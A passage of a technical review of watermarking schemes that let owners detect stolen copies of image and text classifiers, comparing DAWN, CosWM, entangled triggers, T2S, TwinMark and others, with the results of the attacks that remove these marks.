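| German traffic signs, 5 layers | 47 | 0.184 | 91.50 | 61.00 / 61.43 | 98.23 |
| CIFAR-10, 9 layers | 109 | 0.068 | 84.53 | 60.03 / 60.95 | 71.17 |
| German traffic signs, ResNet | 47 | 0.047 | 98.42 | 97.43 / 97.72 | 100 |
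| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 109 | 0.109 | 94.66 | 88.27 / 88.41 | 100 |
| Caltech-256, ResNet | 27 | 0.027 | 74.62 | 72.74 / 71.98 | 93.54 |

All six copies comfortably passed the 50 per cent threshold. The paper gives inconsistent trigger-match rates for the copy of the traffic-sign ResNet, but the 72.54 per cent reported in the appendix is also above the threshold. These rates are far higher than those for entangled triggers, which is unsurprising because the thief trains directly on DAWN's triggers.

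The CIFAR-10 and Caltech-256 ResNets are the most persuasive cases because their copies were accurate enough to be useful to a thief, and the mark barely affected their accuracy. Two of the PRADA copies were only about 61 per cent accurate, so their high match rates are weaker evidence of how the mark performs in a successful theft.

The PRADA results show that the mark also works with hard labels, where the interface returns only the top class. It works because the mark makes the top class itself false.

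### How a thief can lose the mark

A copy has to memorise each trigger as an isolated exception, so training methods that discourage memorisation might stop it from learning the mark. Szyller and colleagues tried dropout, which switches off random units during training, and weight decay, which penalises large weights. They gave the thief the complete training set, with correct labels for everything except 250 triggers.

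These methods did not remove the mark from the larger ResNets for traffic signs and CIFAR-10. But a nine-layer CIFAR-10 network matched only 25 per cent of the triggers when trained with dropout, compared with 92 per cent with plain training. Its accuracy was 77 per cent with dropout and 79 per cent with plain training.

To fix this, the paper raises the tolerance to 0.8, so that a suspect model needs to match only a fifth of the triggers. With 250 triggers and ten classes, an unrelated model would reach that level about once in 600,000 trials. A match is therefore strong evidence against a client the owner already suspects, but it is too weak for a search through a million clients, which would produce one or two false matches on average.

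Accuracy jumped up and down during training with dropout or weight decay, so the thief needs correctly labelled pictures to know when to stop. Someone who is stealing a model because they lack labels may not have any to use for this.

Searching the recorded answers for triggers didn't help the thief much. One method clusters the training pictures by the activations they produce in the copy and treats the smaller clusters as suspicious. It found 67 of the 250 triggers on average, but it also threw out 26.4 per cent of the ordinary pictures, so the thief could have done as well by discarding pictures at random. DAWN's triggers are ordinary photographs without a shared pattern, and their activations are scattered among those of the other pictures.

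Copying the copy was much more effective. The thief queries the first copy with new pictures and trains a second model on its answers. These answers contain no deliberate errors because DAWN doesn't protect the copy's interface. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the second copy matched 11.88 per cent of the triggers, close to the 10 per cent expected by chance, while accuracy fell from 88.41 to 84.85 per cent. For Caltech-256, the match rate fell to 9.67 per cent, and accuracy dropped by only one point. The second traffic-sign copy matched 17.64 per cent, well above the 2.3 per cent expected by chance but too low to pass the test. Retraining the first copy on new pictures worked about as well.

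In the PRADA attacks, copying twice ruined the model. Szyller and colleagues conclude that DAWN cannot stop a thief with unlimited access to natural pictures, but can protect models for which suitable pictures are scarce, such as medical image classifiers. A thief has a practically unlimited supply of everyday photographs.

In *Neural Honeytrace*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2025) later tested DAWN on four image collections. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, DAWN's success rate was between 41 and 50 per cent against every attack except one. The 50 per cent ceiling probably comes from their assumption that thieves send half of all queries. If the test includes triggers sent to other customers, the stolen copy was not trained on about half of them. In that case, the rates are not comparable with those in the table, where the owner tests only the triggers sent to the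 thief.

The exception was the Smoothing Attack, in which the thief sends several altered versions of each picture and trains on the average of the answers. On CIFAR-10 this reduced DAWN's success rate from 49.11 to 6.45 per cent and lowered the copy's accuracy by less than half a point. On CUB-200 the success rate fell to 0.24 per cent, but the copy also lost 5.5 points of accuracy. The coarse summary should make such averaging less effective, because altered versions of a trigger would mostly get the same false label. Xu and colleagues describe DAWN as random label flipping, without the summary, so a complete version might resist the attack better.

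A thief can also interfere with the ownership test by checking each incoming picture against the list of queries used in the theft and changing the answer if it appears there. An exact search takes about 30 milliseconds. The owner can defeat this search by adding a little noise to the triggers, which the copies in the table tolerated. The thief then has to look for a near match. Comparing a picture with 100,000 stored ImageNet photographs took over seven seconds when Szyller and colleagues measured it, but approximate search methods are much faster, so this obstacle looks weaker than the paper suggests.

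### What thieves and honest customers notice

DAWN relies on the thief having no prior expectation of the right answer and accepting whatever the interface returns. This is a reasonable assumption for an automated attack using many unlabelled pictures. But anyone who looks at a photograph of a stop sign labelled "yield" can see the mistake, and a thief with another decent classifier could compare its answers with the interface's and discard those that disagree. This would also discard some correct answers, especially on difficult pictures. The assumption fails with text because false answers are easier to recognise.

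Honest customers receive false answers at the same rate as thieves. Szyller and colleagues put the loss of accuracy at 0.03 to 0.5 per cent and call it negligible. The rates in their table range from one deliberately wrong answer in about 3,700 to one in about 235. These averages understate the problem for a customer whose query happens to be a trigger, because the false answer may come with high confidence and asking again produces the same one. An owner could hardly defend that in medical imaging, which Szyller and colleagues give as an example of a field where data is scarce.

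### Why averaging defeats false labels

In ensemble distillation, a thief sends each picture to several classifiers and trains a copy on the average of their soft labels. This tends to produce a better copy than using a single source model, and it weakens DAWN's triggers even if the thief doesn't try to find them.

Suppose the thief queries four classifiers, only one of which uses DAWN, and averages their answers. For a trigger picture of a cat, the marked classifier returns "frog" with probability 0.9, while the other three return "cat" with probability 0.9. The average gives "cat" at least 0.67 and "frog" at most 0.30, so the copy learns the right label. If all four use DAWN with different keys, they give false answers for different pictures, so the correct answers still outweigh each false one.

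*Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation* (Charette, Chu and colleagues, 2022) introduced CosWM, which spreads a small, regular change over all the classifier's answers so that the mark doesn't depend on any single one. Averaging those answers with other models' answers weakens the mark but does not remove it.

### A wave in the class probabilities

The secret key has three parts: a target class $i^*$, a frequency $f_w$, and a random list of numbers $v$ with one entry for each value in the picture. Multiplying each picture value by its entry in $v$ and adding up the results gives a single number, the projection

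$$p(x) = v^{\top} x$$

The owner uses it to compute a wave,

$$a_i(x) = \begin{cases} \cos(f_w\, p(x)) & \text{if } i = i^* \\ \cos(f_w\, p(x) + \pi) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The added $\pi$ turns the wave upside down, so the other classes go down when the target class goes up. If the classifier has $m$ classes and gives class $i$ the probability $q_i$, the interface returns

$$\hat q_i = \begin{cases} \dfrac{q_i + \varepsilon\,(1 + a_i(x))}{1 + 2\varepsilon} & \text{if } i = i^* \\[2ex] \dfrac{q_i + \varepsilon\,(1 + a_i(x))/(m-1)}{1 + 2\varepsilon} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

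where $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the mark. The division keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1 with a total of 1.

If $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and the classifier gives the target class a probability of 0.9 for some picture, the interface returns $(0.9 + 0.1)/1.1 \approx 0.91$ at the top of the wave and $0.9/1.1 \approx 0.82$ at the bottom. Someone who sees a single answer can't tell whether 0.82 is the classifier's real confidence, but many answers plotted against the secret projection trace a cosine.

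Adding the wave to a finished classifier could reduce its accuracy by an amount the owner can't bound in advance. Charette and colleagues therefore also use $\hat q$ in place of $q$ in the training loss, so the model learns to classify well with the wave added. This is why CosWM, unlike DAWN, requires the owner to retrain an existing model.

A thief who trains a copy on the soft labels also trains the wave into it. No trigger is necessary, because every answer contains part of the pattern. The projection is hard to guess because $v$ has 3,072 entries, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, and the wave looks like noise along a different random projection.

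### Finding the wave with a periodogram

The owner tests a suspect model with pictures that the thief sent to the interface, assuming the owner has stored them. For each picture, the owner records the secret projection and the suspect's probability for the target class. The test therefore needs soft labels from the suspect as well, whereas DAWN's test needs only hard labels.

The owner discards pictures for which the suspect classifier gives the target class a low probability. An unmarked classifier would return values near 1 for most of the remaining pictures, which makes a wave in the suspect's values easier to see.

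A periodogram then measures how well a cosine of each possible frequency fits the points. The projections fall at irregular intervals, so Charette and colleagues use the Lomb–Scargle periodogram, which astronomers developed for unevenly timed observations. At frequency $f$ its value is

$$P(f) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\chi_0^2 - \chi_f^2\right)$$

Here $\chi_0^2$ is the total squared error of the best horizontal line through the points, and $\chi_f^2$ is the total squared error of the best cosine with frequency $f$. If the line has an error of 10 and the best cosine with frequency 30 has an error of 2, then $P(30) = 4$. If the best cosine with frequency 17 has an error of 9.8, then $P(17) = 0.1$. For a copy, $P$ should have a sharp peak at the secret frequency. The strength of the mark is the average of $P$ in a narrow window around that frequency, divided by the average outside the window.

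In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, the researchers set $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $f_w = 30$, so one full wave spanned about 0.21 on the projection scale. The marked classifier's accuracy was within 1 per cent of an unmarked one's. A copy of the marked classifier had a prominent peak at 30. A copy of the unmarked classifier had no peak, and neither did the marked classifier's copy when the researchers tested it with the wrong projection.

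### Why averaging leaves the wave in place

If the thief averages the answers of $N$ classifiers, one of which contains the wave, the average contains the same wave at $1/N$ of its height. The other classifiers' outputs have no regular pattern at the secret frequency along the secret projection, so they neither cancel nor reinforce it. With eight classifiers and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the target class's average probability still rises and falls by about 0.018 on either side of its middle value.

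The periodogram uses squared errors, so a wave an eighth as high has only a sixty-fourth of the power. The owner can compensate with more queries or a larger $\varepsilon$. Charette and colleagues could reliably detect the mark with 100 usable answers when the thief had copied one classifier, and with 1,000 when the thief had averaged eight.

If several of the averaged classifiers contain waves with different keys, each owner can look for their own wave. The other waves run along other projections, so they only add noise.

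Charette and colleagues also offer a proof that a good copy must carry the mark. For a copy of one classifier their bound is

$$P(f_w) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\chi_0^2 - \chi_{\text{source}}^2 - L\right)$$

where $\chi_{\text{source}}^2$ is the error left after fitting a cosine to the source model's outputs, and $L$ is the total squared difference between the copy's outputs and the source model's. If the source traces a nearly perfect cosine and the copy imitates it closely, both subtracted terms are small and the peak must be high.

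The published proof has a gap. It applies the triangle inequality to squared errors, where it can fail. For example, two errors of 1 in the same direction make an error of 2, whose square is 4, but the proof's inequality would limit it to 2. For a single source model, doubling both subtracted terms gives a correct bound with much the same meaning. With several source models, one of those terms includes all the ordinary variation in the unmarked classifiers' answers, which is too large to double. The original bound would then need the errors to be roughly uncorrelated. That is plausible, but the theorem doesn't state it as an assumption, so the case for CosWM under averaging depends on the experiments.

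### How CosWM compared with DAWN

The experiments used CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST, with half of each training set for the source models and half for the copies. All the networks were 18-layer ResNets. Charette and colleagues compared CosWM with DAWN and with Fingerprinting, which leaves the source model unmarked and looks for adversarial examples that fool both the source and its copies.

Each test took 10 copies of a marked classifier and 100 models not copied from it, and ranked all 110 by the strength of the owner's mark. The ranking was scored by its mean average precision, which is 1 when every copy ranks above every other model. The tests covered 10 marked classifiers and several strengths of each mark, with the loss of accuracy kept within 1 per cent.

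When the thief copied one classifier or averaged two, the best scores of CosWM and DAWN were about equal, and both were well above Fingerprinting's. When the thief averaged four or eight, CosWM did clearly better than DAWN and Fingerprinting. The order was similar on both datasets and when every classifier in the average had its own mark.

A thief who has some correct labels can also train on those. When the thief weighted the correct labels and the averaged answers of up to four classifiers equally, CosWM still gave very high scores on CIFAR-10. With eight classifiers, a high score required a stronger wave and a larger loss of accuracy.

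These scores come from rankings, but an owner with a single suspect model needs a threshold with a known false positive rate. DAWN's formula is an attempt to provide one. An owner using CosWM would have to measure signal strengths on many unrelated models to find out how high they go by chance.

The choice of frequency made little difference. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and up to four classifiers, the signal was generally more than five times the noise at every tested frequency from 30 to 1,000,000. At the highest frequency, a full wave spans only about six millionths on the projection scale, so two nearly identical photographs can fall at opposite ends of it. The copy probably memorised the source model's probabilities for individual training pictures, which the test also uses, rather than learning such a wave as a general rule. If so, an owner who has not kept the thief's queries should choose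 a low frequency.

The 1 per cent limit on lost accuracy also does not account for one harm to honest customers. CosWM rarely changes the top class, but it distorts the probabilities in every answer. For the same underlying confidence, the reported probability of the target class can vary by 0.09 when $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and by 0.29 when $\varepsilon = 0.2$. That would matter to a clinic that sends a scan to a specialist whenever the probability of disease exceeds a threshold.

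### When the thief has only hard labels

Charette and colleagues did not test CosWM against a thief who receives only hard labels, but the formula suggests that little of the mark would survive. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and ten classes, the wave can change the top class only if the target class's probability is less than 0.1 below the highest, or is itself the highest by less than about 0.011.

Xu and colleagues make a more general argument from information theory. A hard label has no spare capacity for a second message, so it can't carry a mark unless some of the labels are changed. DAWN changes labels, and in Xu and colleagues' tests its success rate on CIFAR-10 was 49.44 per cent when the thief trained on hard labels, about the same as with soft ones. An owner whose interface returns only hard labels therefore has to give some customers wrong answers to embed a mark.

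Even when the interface returns full probabilities, a thief can avoid CosWM's mark by keeping only the top class, but this makes the copy less accurate. In Xu and colleagues' tests on classifiers protected by DAWN, training on hard labels (the top class alone) instead of soft labels (the full probabilities) reduced the copy's accuracy from 85.44 to 81.09 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 73.62 to 50.61 per cent on the 200 kinds of bird in CUB-200. A thief might accept the loss on CIFAR-10, but the CUB-200 copy was wrong about half the time.

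## How the classifier watermarks fared in later tests

Most results so far come from the watermarks' designers, who chose the attacks and mostly tested on small images. If a watermark was already fragile in classifiers, we can learn little about text from its failure in text generators.

### Eleven schemes against a common set of attacks

Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *SoK*, tested eleven schemes under the same conditions. The schemes included the weight bits of Uchida and colleagues, the random-label triggers of Adi and colleagues, the three kinds of trigger from Zhang and colleagues, entangled triggers, and DAWN. The other four either hide a message in a network's weights or activations, or use adversarial examples as triggers. The study did not test CosWM.

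The source models were accurate enough to be worth stealing, scoring 94.20 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 75.48 per cent on ImageNet, which has over 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Some attacks altered each picture before it reached the stolen model, some changed the stolen model's weights, and some, called extraction attacks, trained a new model on the source model's outputs. In an extraction attack, the thief could use the owner's whole training set, labelled by the source model.

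An attack succeeded if it pushed the mark below a detection threshold and left a model at most five percentage points less accurate than the source. A scheme counted as robust only if the owner could find settings under which every attack failed. Lukas and colleagues treated this as a game in which the thief scores $V_{ij}$ when the owner picks settings $i$ and the thief picks attack $j$. A failed attack scores zero, and a successful one scores the accuracy of the stolen model. The owner then picks the settings that achieve

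$$\min_i \max_j V_{ij}$$

Most of the original papers gave no usable threshold, so Lukas and colleagues measured one. They tested 100 random keys on each of 30 unmarked models for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet, and set the threshold so that an unmarked model would exceed it about 5 per cent of the time. This favours the owner; on CIFAR-10, DAWN's threshold was 16.4 per cent of triggers, whereas its designers had asked for 50.

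No scheme was robust. On CIFAR-10, the thief could remove any of the marks and lose less than one point of accuracy. On ImageNet, removing the entangled mark lowered accuracy by three points, and removing any of the others lowered it by at most two. Extraction was the most effective kind of attack, especially transfer learning, in which the thief starts from a network already trained on other pictures.

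The entangled mark did better than most. It survived ordinary retraining on both datasets, as Jia and colleagues had claimed it would, but transfer learning removed it on both. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the mark sits in low-level features, which a pretrained network already has and does not relearn from the source model. They also say that transfer learning removed all eleven marks on CIFAR-10, although their results table shows DAWN surviving it there. Combining two attacks removed every mark on both datasets.

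Computing costs would deter few attackers. Training the ImageNet model from scratch cost about $43 on rented hardware, and transfer learning cost about $10. Data was the larger obstacle, since a successful attack on ImageNet needed at least 500,000 images, compared with about 5,000 for transfer learning on CIFAR-10.

This is a worst-case standard. A scheme fails if even one of dozens of attacks succeeds, and the thief is assumed to know which scheme the owner uses. A less informed thief might well leave the mark in place. The study also found that embedding the entangled mark, or one of Zhang and colleagues' marks, could make a classifier unable to recognize an entire class. This is easy to miss in overall accuracy, because losing one class on ImageNet lowers it by only about 0.1 points.

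### Wider margins and blended pictures

Later researchers tried to make copies more likely to reproduce the planted labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Margin-based Neural Network Watermarking*, enlarge the region around each trigger in which the classifier gives the planted label. A copy then only has to reproduce that region roughly, rather than match the source model exactly at the trigger.

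*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that a copy will learn a pattern it has never seen. The owner blends pictures from two ordinary classes and gives the blend the label of a third, so the thief's own queries contain the image content used to make the triggers. *Not Just Change the Labels, Learn the Features* (Li, Maharana and Guo, 2024) is similar, but its triggers are pictures that already show features of more than one class.

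Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Class-feature Watermark*, tested the first two repairs alongside the entangled mark. The thieves in their tests made 25,000 queries using two published extraction attacks. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and its last column gives the mark's success after the thief also tried to remove it from the copy. An unmarked classifier was 93.55 per cent accurate.

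| Mark | Source accuracy | Success in unmarked model | Success in source | Success in copies | Copy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 91.98 | 17.53 | 99.88 | 99.32 to 99.65 | 5.88 |
| Margin-based | 73.77 | 10.00 | 100 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| MEA-Defender | 85.93 | 0.96 | 96.50 | 99.14 to 99.20 | 4.76 |

The margin-based mark did not survive copying. Copies of the marked model matched one trigger in ten, the same as an unmarked model. The mark also lowered the source model's accuracy by about 20 points, which Xiao and colleagues attribute mainly to its incompatibility with data augmentation, the standard practice of training on slightly altered versions of each picture. A classifier this inaccurate is not a fair test of the idea, but few owners would accept such a large drop in accuracy.

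MEA-Defender's watermark survived copying but lowered the classifier's accuracy by 7.6 points. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, it lowered accuracy by almost 14 points, and the watermark's success rate in the copies was between 67.70 and 72.81 per cent.

### Why the entangled mark scored both 15 and 99 per cent

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, also copied CIFAR-10 classifiers with the entangled mark and found a success rate of 15.00 per cent. This is close to the 18.74 per cent that Jia and colleagues had reported and far below the 99 per cent in the table.

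The pictures the thief used to query the model probably explain much of the gap. Jia and colleagues and Mei and colleagues gave the thief the owner's training pictures. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, the thief had only 5 per cent of those pictures and took at least nine tenths of the queries from ImageNet. When Mei and colleagues tried an attack that uses only synthetic pictures, the success rate of the entangled mark in the copy was 87.40 per cent. A plain trigger reached 84.80 per cent, compared with 1.20 per cent when the thief used the owner's pictures. Lukas and colleagues had seen the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where almost every mark survived if the thief queried with photographs from another collection.

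So these marks do not depend on the thief having the owner's data, and they fare worst when the thief does have it. Mei and colleagues suggest that learning the task partly offsets the mark on familiar pictures but not on unfamiliar ones. The two groups also used different code for the entangled mark, which may explain some of the difference.

MEA-Defender's results are even harder to establish. Mei and colleagues point out that its designers report a rate of 84.40 per cent in one place and 71.05 per cent in another for what appear to be the same conditions. When Mei and colleagues ran the published code themselves, they got lower rates than most of those reported.

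### A class made of unrelated pictures

Xiao and colleagues mainly studied a thief who copies a model and then tries to remove the watermark from the copy. They gave this thief a small set of the owner's training pictures and a removal method designed for entangled marks. They report that the method cut the success of existing marks by at least 88.79 per cent, a figure that seems to describe marked source models. Marks in the copies in the table survived no better, and removal lowered the accuracy of the copies with entangled and MEA-Defender marks by less than one point.

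Their results on copies don't support their claim that eight earlier removal methods fail against such marks. One of the eight reduced the entangled mark to 5.31 per cent and MEA-Defender's to 5.20 per cent, so the marks were vulnerable before the new method existed.

Xiao and colleagues trace the weakness to how owners make triggers. Most triggers are altered ordinary pictures, so the classifier has to learn a boundary between each original and its altered version, and the removal method disturbs those boundaries. Class-Feature Watermarks avoid such boundaries by using pictures from outside the task. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten unrelated classes and trains the classifier to give them all the same label. A model that wasn't copied from the owner's should give them many different labels.

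As with earlier triggers, the mark still has to reach a copy whose training data contains none of these pictures. Xiao and colleagues argue that it cannot do so if the triggers' activations are at right angles to those of the thief's queries in any layer. They therefore measure entanglement by the angle between average activations:

$$\mathrm{RE} = \min_l \frac{|\bar w_l \cdot \bar d_l|}{\lVert \bar w_l \rVert\, \lVert \bar d_l \rVert}$$

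Here $\bar w_l$ is the average activation of the triggers in layer $l$, and $\bar d_l$ is that of ordinary pictures. The similarity is 0 if the two averages are at right angles in any layer and 1 if they point the same way in every layer. After the initial training, the owner fine-tunes the model to increase this similarity. A second term in the loss keeps the triggers' activations close together along the directions in which copying is likely to distort them.

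The similarity term did the most to help the watermark survive copying. In a CIFAR-10 copy, 57.33 per cent of the mark survived without either term, and 92.00 per cent survived with the similarity term alone. With the loss that Jia and colleagues had used, 73.33 per cent survived, but that loss lowered the source model's accuracy by over three percentage points.

After watermark removal, many triggers move together from the planted label to one other class, so Xiao and colleagues' ownership test adds the shares of both labels. The table gives percentages, with ranges covering the two extraction attacks.

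| Data | Unmarked model, both labels | Copy, both labels | After removal, both labels | After removal, planted label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12.00 | 88.00 to 94.00 | 74.67 to 79.33 | 65.60 |
| CIFAR-20 | 6.67 | 81.33 to 85.33 | 64.67 to 70.67 | 56.00 |
| Imagenette | 11.35 | 83.33 to 86.67 | 73.33 to 76.67 | 61.33 |
| DBPedia | 15.39 | 94.32 to 97.33 | 80.64 to 88.72 | 73.45 |
| Speech Commands | 8.66 | 94.00 to 95.00 | 79.35 to 82.12 | 70.12 |

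Xiao and colleagues report a rate of at least 70.15 per cent after copying and removal, but one of their own results is 64.67 per cent. The planted label alone gives 56.00 to 73.45 per cent. These rates are still far above those of the unmarked models. However, an owner who chose the second label after seeing the suspect's answers would make an innocent model look guiltier. Xiao and colleagues argue that the owner can predict this label from the source model, and a fair test would require the owner to commit to it in advance.

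The watermark did as well on DBPedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, as it did on images. Text input is evidently no obstacle when the model still outputs a label from a short list.

### Rehearsing the theft during training

Jia and colleagues could find out whether a setting worked only by copying the model and testing the copy. T2S, short for Tuning to Survive, makes this trial part of the training. The owner starts with a marked source model and an unmarked classifier that plays the part of the copy. In each round, the simulated copy takes one training step towards the source model's answers on ordinary pictures:

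$$\theta_S' = \theta_S - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{copy}}}{\partial \theta_S}$$

where $\theta_S$ is the copy's weights, $\lambda$ is the step size and $L_{\text{copy}}$ is the difference between the two models' answers. The owner then measures the updated copy's loss on the triggers, $L_{\text{trigger}}$, and works out how a change in the source model's weights $\theta_T$ would have reduced it:

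$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}}{\partial \theta_T} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{trigger}}}{\partial \theta_S'} \cdot \frac{\partial \theta_S'}{\partial \theta_T}$$

Suppose each model has a single weight, with $L_{\text{copy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta_S - \theta_T)^2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$. Then $\theta_S' = 0.9\,\theta_S + 0.1\,\theta_T$, so raising the source model's weight by 1 raises the copy's weight by 0.1. If a higher weight would help the copy recognise triggers, the owner raises the source model's weight. A second term in the update protects accuracy on ordinary pictures.

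SSW, which Tan, Zhong and colleagues proposed in *Deep Neural Network Watermarking Against Model Extraction Attack* (2023), also simulates the theft, but uses the result to adjust the triggers, whereas T2S keeps them fixed. In the main CIFAR-10 tests, the triggers were 500 pictures of trucks with a learned pattern, all labelled "frog".

The table shows the watermark's percentage success rate in copied models when the thief used the owner's training images with soft or hard labels. The SSW figures are for the version that did better on these tests.

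| Data | Entangled, soft / hard | SSW, soft / hard | T2S, soft / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.00 / 0.60 | 89.60 / 72.40 | 99.87 / 97.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.76 / 3.62 | 92.73 / 34.75 | 95.42 / 68.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 43.76 / 10.37 | 89.28 / 88.02 | 93.93 / 90.40 |

T2S lowered the source models' accuracy by about half a percentage point or less, and unmarked models gave the planted label less than 1 per cent of the time. The mark clearly depended on the rehearsal, since without it the same triggers had a success rate of 3.73 per cent in CIFAR-10 copies. The hard-label results are more surprising because T2S, unlike DAWN, never falsifies answers. The source model's top classes on ordinary pictures were evidently enough to transfer the mark to the copies.

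The method's drawback is its memory use, because it needs to calculate second derivatives. One pass over CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet took 425 seconds and used 4.9 gigabytes of memory. Mei and colleagues recommend the method for models of moderate size.

### One message in two outputs

Some services return a picture's features, the list of numbers from which a classifier computes its answer, either alongside class scores or instead of them. A thief can copy either output. *Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, September 2026) introduced TwinMark, which writes the same secret message into both.

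For the features, the owner takes a fixed set of $L$ pictures, scales each picture's feature list $u(x)$ to length 1, and computes

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} u(x_\ell)\, u(x_\ell)^{\top}, \qquad s_k = \mathrm{tr}(W_k \Sigma)$$

Each entry of $\Sigma$ is the average product of two features. The secret table $W_k$ gives each entry a weight, and the sign of the weighted sum $s_k$ is bit $k$ of the message. Training pushes every sum toward the correct sign. A copy that imitates the features will have similar averages even if its errors on individual pictures are large, because those errors partly cancel.

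The owner adds a small secret pattern to the class scores, and the pattern depends on the predicted class. Averaging a suspect model's scores over many pictures of one class reveals the pattern for that class. Each class carries the same message with a different secret set of signs reversed, so 100 classes provide 100 different measurements of the message.

Karim and colleagues tested a 64-bit message on CIFAR-100 against two kinds of theft, in which the copy is trained on either the source model's features or its class probabilities. They used ten pairs of source model and copy for each kind. An unrelated model should match about 32 bits, and 46 matches are enough for detection. Copies trained on features got 3.44 per cent of the bits wrong when the message was read from their features, and copies trained on class probabilities got 11.09 per cent wrong when it was read from their scores.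 The test detected the mark in all twenty copies. Reading the message from each copy's other output gave about 50 per cent errors and no detections, so the mark passed only through the output that the thief imitated.

In the same study, CosWM's detector flagged nine of the ten source models but none of their copies. In a separate comparison with 100 pictures the copies had not trained on, it again detected none, while TwinMark detected nine of the ten copies trained on probabilities. Charette and colleagues had tested CosWM with the thief's own queries, which would favour a copy that had memorised the wave. Karim and colleagues say they compared particular implementations and queries, so their findings don't refute the earlier results, but they do suggest that those results depend on the set-up.

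TwinMark lowered the source models' accuracy by 1.29 points. A nearest-neighbour classifier built on the copies' features lost more, at 4.36 points. A thief who rotates the feature coordinates evades the feature test without losing accuracy. Four of five standard removal methods erased the mark in the scores, but all five lowered the copies' accuracy by at least 11 points. Copies of unmarked models lost about as much, so the marks did not cause that loss, and a gentler removal method might avoid it. The scheme does not cover hard labels.

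When the researchers tested each unmarked source model and its copies with one fresh key, they found no false positives. A wider check with 100 keys per model produced a few, all from two of the keys. One of 100 unmarked copies altered by removal methods also produced a false positive. The first check included only ten independently trained source models, so the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The case for a low rate therefore depends on the statistical theory behind the test.

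### Scale, classes and repeated copying

An owner of a small classifier can now embed a mark that usually survives extraction, even when the copy is trained on hard labels. There is much less evidence for large classifiers. Imagenette has only 9,469 training pictures. The Tiny-ImageNet classifiers protected by T2S were about 50 per cent accurate, and TwinMark's CIFAR-100 classifiers were about 61 per cent accurate, well below those of Adi and colleagues. Scale may help the owner, however, since Lukas and colleagues generally found marks harder to remove on ImageNet.

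The effect of the number of classes depends on the scheme. In the original experiments, entanglement became harder with more classes. With hard labels, T2S fell from 97.56 per cent on ten classes to 68.68 per cent on 100, but it reached 90.40 per cent on the 200 classes of Tiny-ImageNet, so the number of classes alone can't explain the drop. TwinMark's score mark had trouble with too few classes. CIFAR-10's ten classes left little room for a 32-bit message, and the test detected none of the five copies trained on probabilities.

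T2S still worked when the thief used other pictures, with a success rate in copies of between 94 and 100 per cent for queries from four different collections. The rate fell further, to 73.87 per cent on CIFAR-10, when Mei and colleagues trained a smaller network on the source model's answers together with the true labels, with a spread of nearly 19 points between runs. In TwinMark's main study, the copies shared their starting weights with the source models, which a thief with access only to an interface could not arrange. The test still detected 39 of 40 copies that had four other designs and did not share starting weights.

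Copying the copy hardly affected T2S, although it had reduced DAWN's mark to roughly chance level. The second copy gave the planted label for 99.93 per cent of triggers on CIFAR-10 and 96.73 per cent on CIFAR-100. Mei and colleagues also tried pruning and lower numerical precision, but neither removed the mark without first damaging the classifier. They did not report testing T2S against transfer learning or the removal method of Xiao and colleagues, both of which had defeated the entangled mark.

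## What changes when the model writes text

He, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark*, describe their work as the first attempt to catch thieves who copy text generators. They rejected the approach used by DAWN, which plants wrong answers to a few queries, mainly for practical reasons. An owner can't tell thieves from regular users, so they have to store the planted answers sent to everyone. Checking a suspect model against millions of these answers takes a lot of computation, and if the model runs behind a paid interface, the owner pays for every test query.

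For pictures, the storage and computation needed are modest. Szyller and colleagues estimated that the triggers for a million clients would take up at most a few terabytes. For their largest classifier, checking a suspect against the lists of 100,000 clients takes 2.7 million queries, or about seven hours on one graphics processor. A first pass with only five pictures per client would take an hour and a quarter. They assumed the judge could query the suspect for free. Text generators are slower and usually charge by the token, so the objection about query costs has some force for text. But it applies to an owner searching through every client, since an owner who suspects one client needs only that client's short list.

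A more interesting reason, given in a footnote to the same paper, is that a finite trigger set is "sparse for generation". People send a translation service so many different sentences that any fixed list covers almost none of them. He et al. wanted a rule that applies whenever certain common words appear, so that a large share of answers would carry part of the watermark.

Zhao, Wang and Li (2023), in *Protecting Language Generation Models via Invisible Watermarking*, gave two other reasons. A backdoor in the source model may not transfer to a copy, and CosWM, the scheme that adds a cosine wave to class probabilities, applies only to image classification. The first reason is true but not specific to text. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, had already found that distillation removes marks independent of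 a network's main task, and the plain triggers that Jia and colleagues tested also did badly in copied classifiers. The second reason describes what CosWM was built for but doesn't explain which part of it fails on text.

Zhao, Li and Wang had been more specific a year earlier. *Distillation-Resistant Watermarking for Model Protection in NLP* (2022) argued that defences designed for images don't apply to language because language consists of discrete tokens, whereas images are continuous and easy to modify. That claim covers two problems, one with the model's outputs and one with its inputs.

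### Samples instead of probabilities

CosWM marks a model's output by slightly changing its probabilities. A thief copying a text generator ordinarily doesn't receive those probabilities, so the mark can't pass directly to the copy. DAWN avoids this problem because it already works with hard labels.

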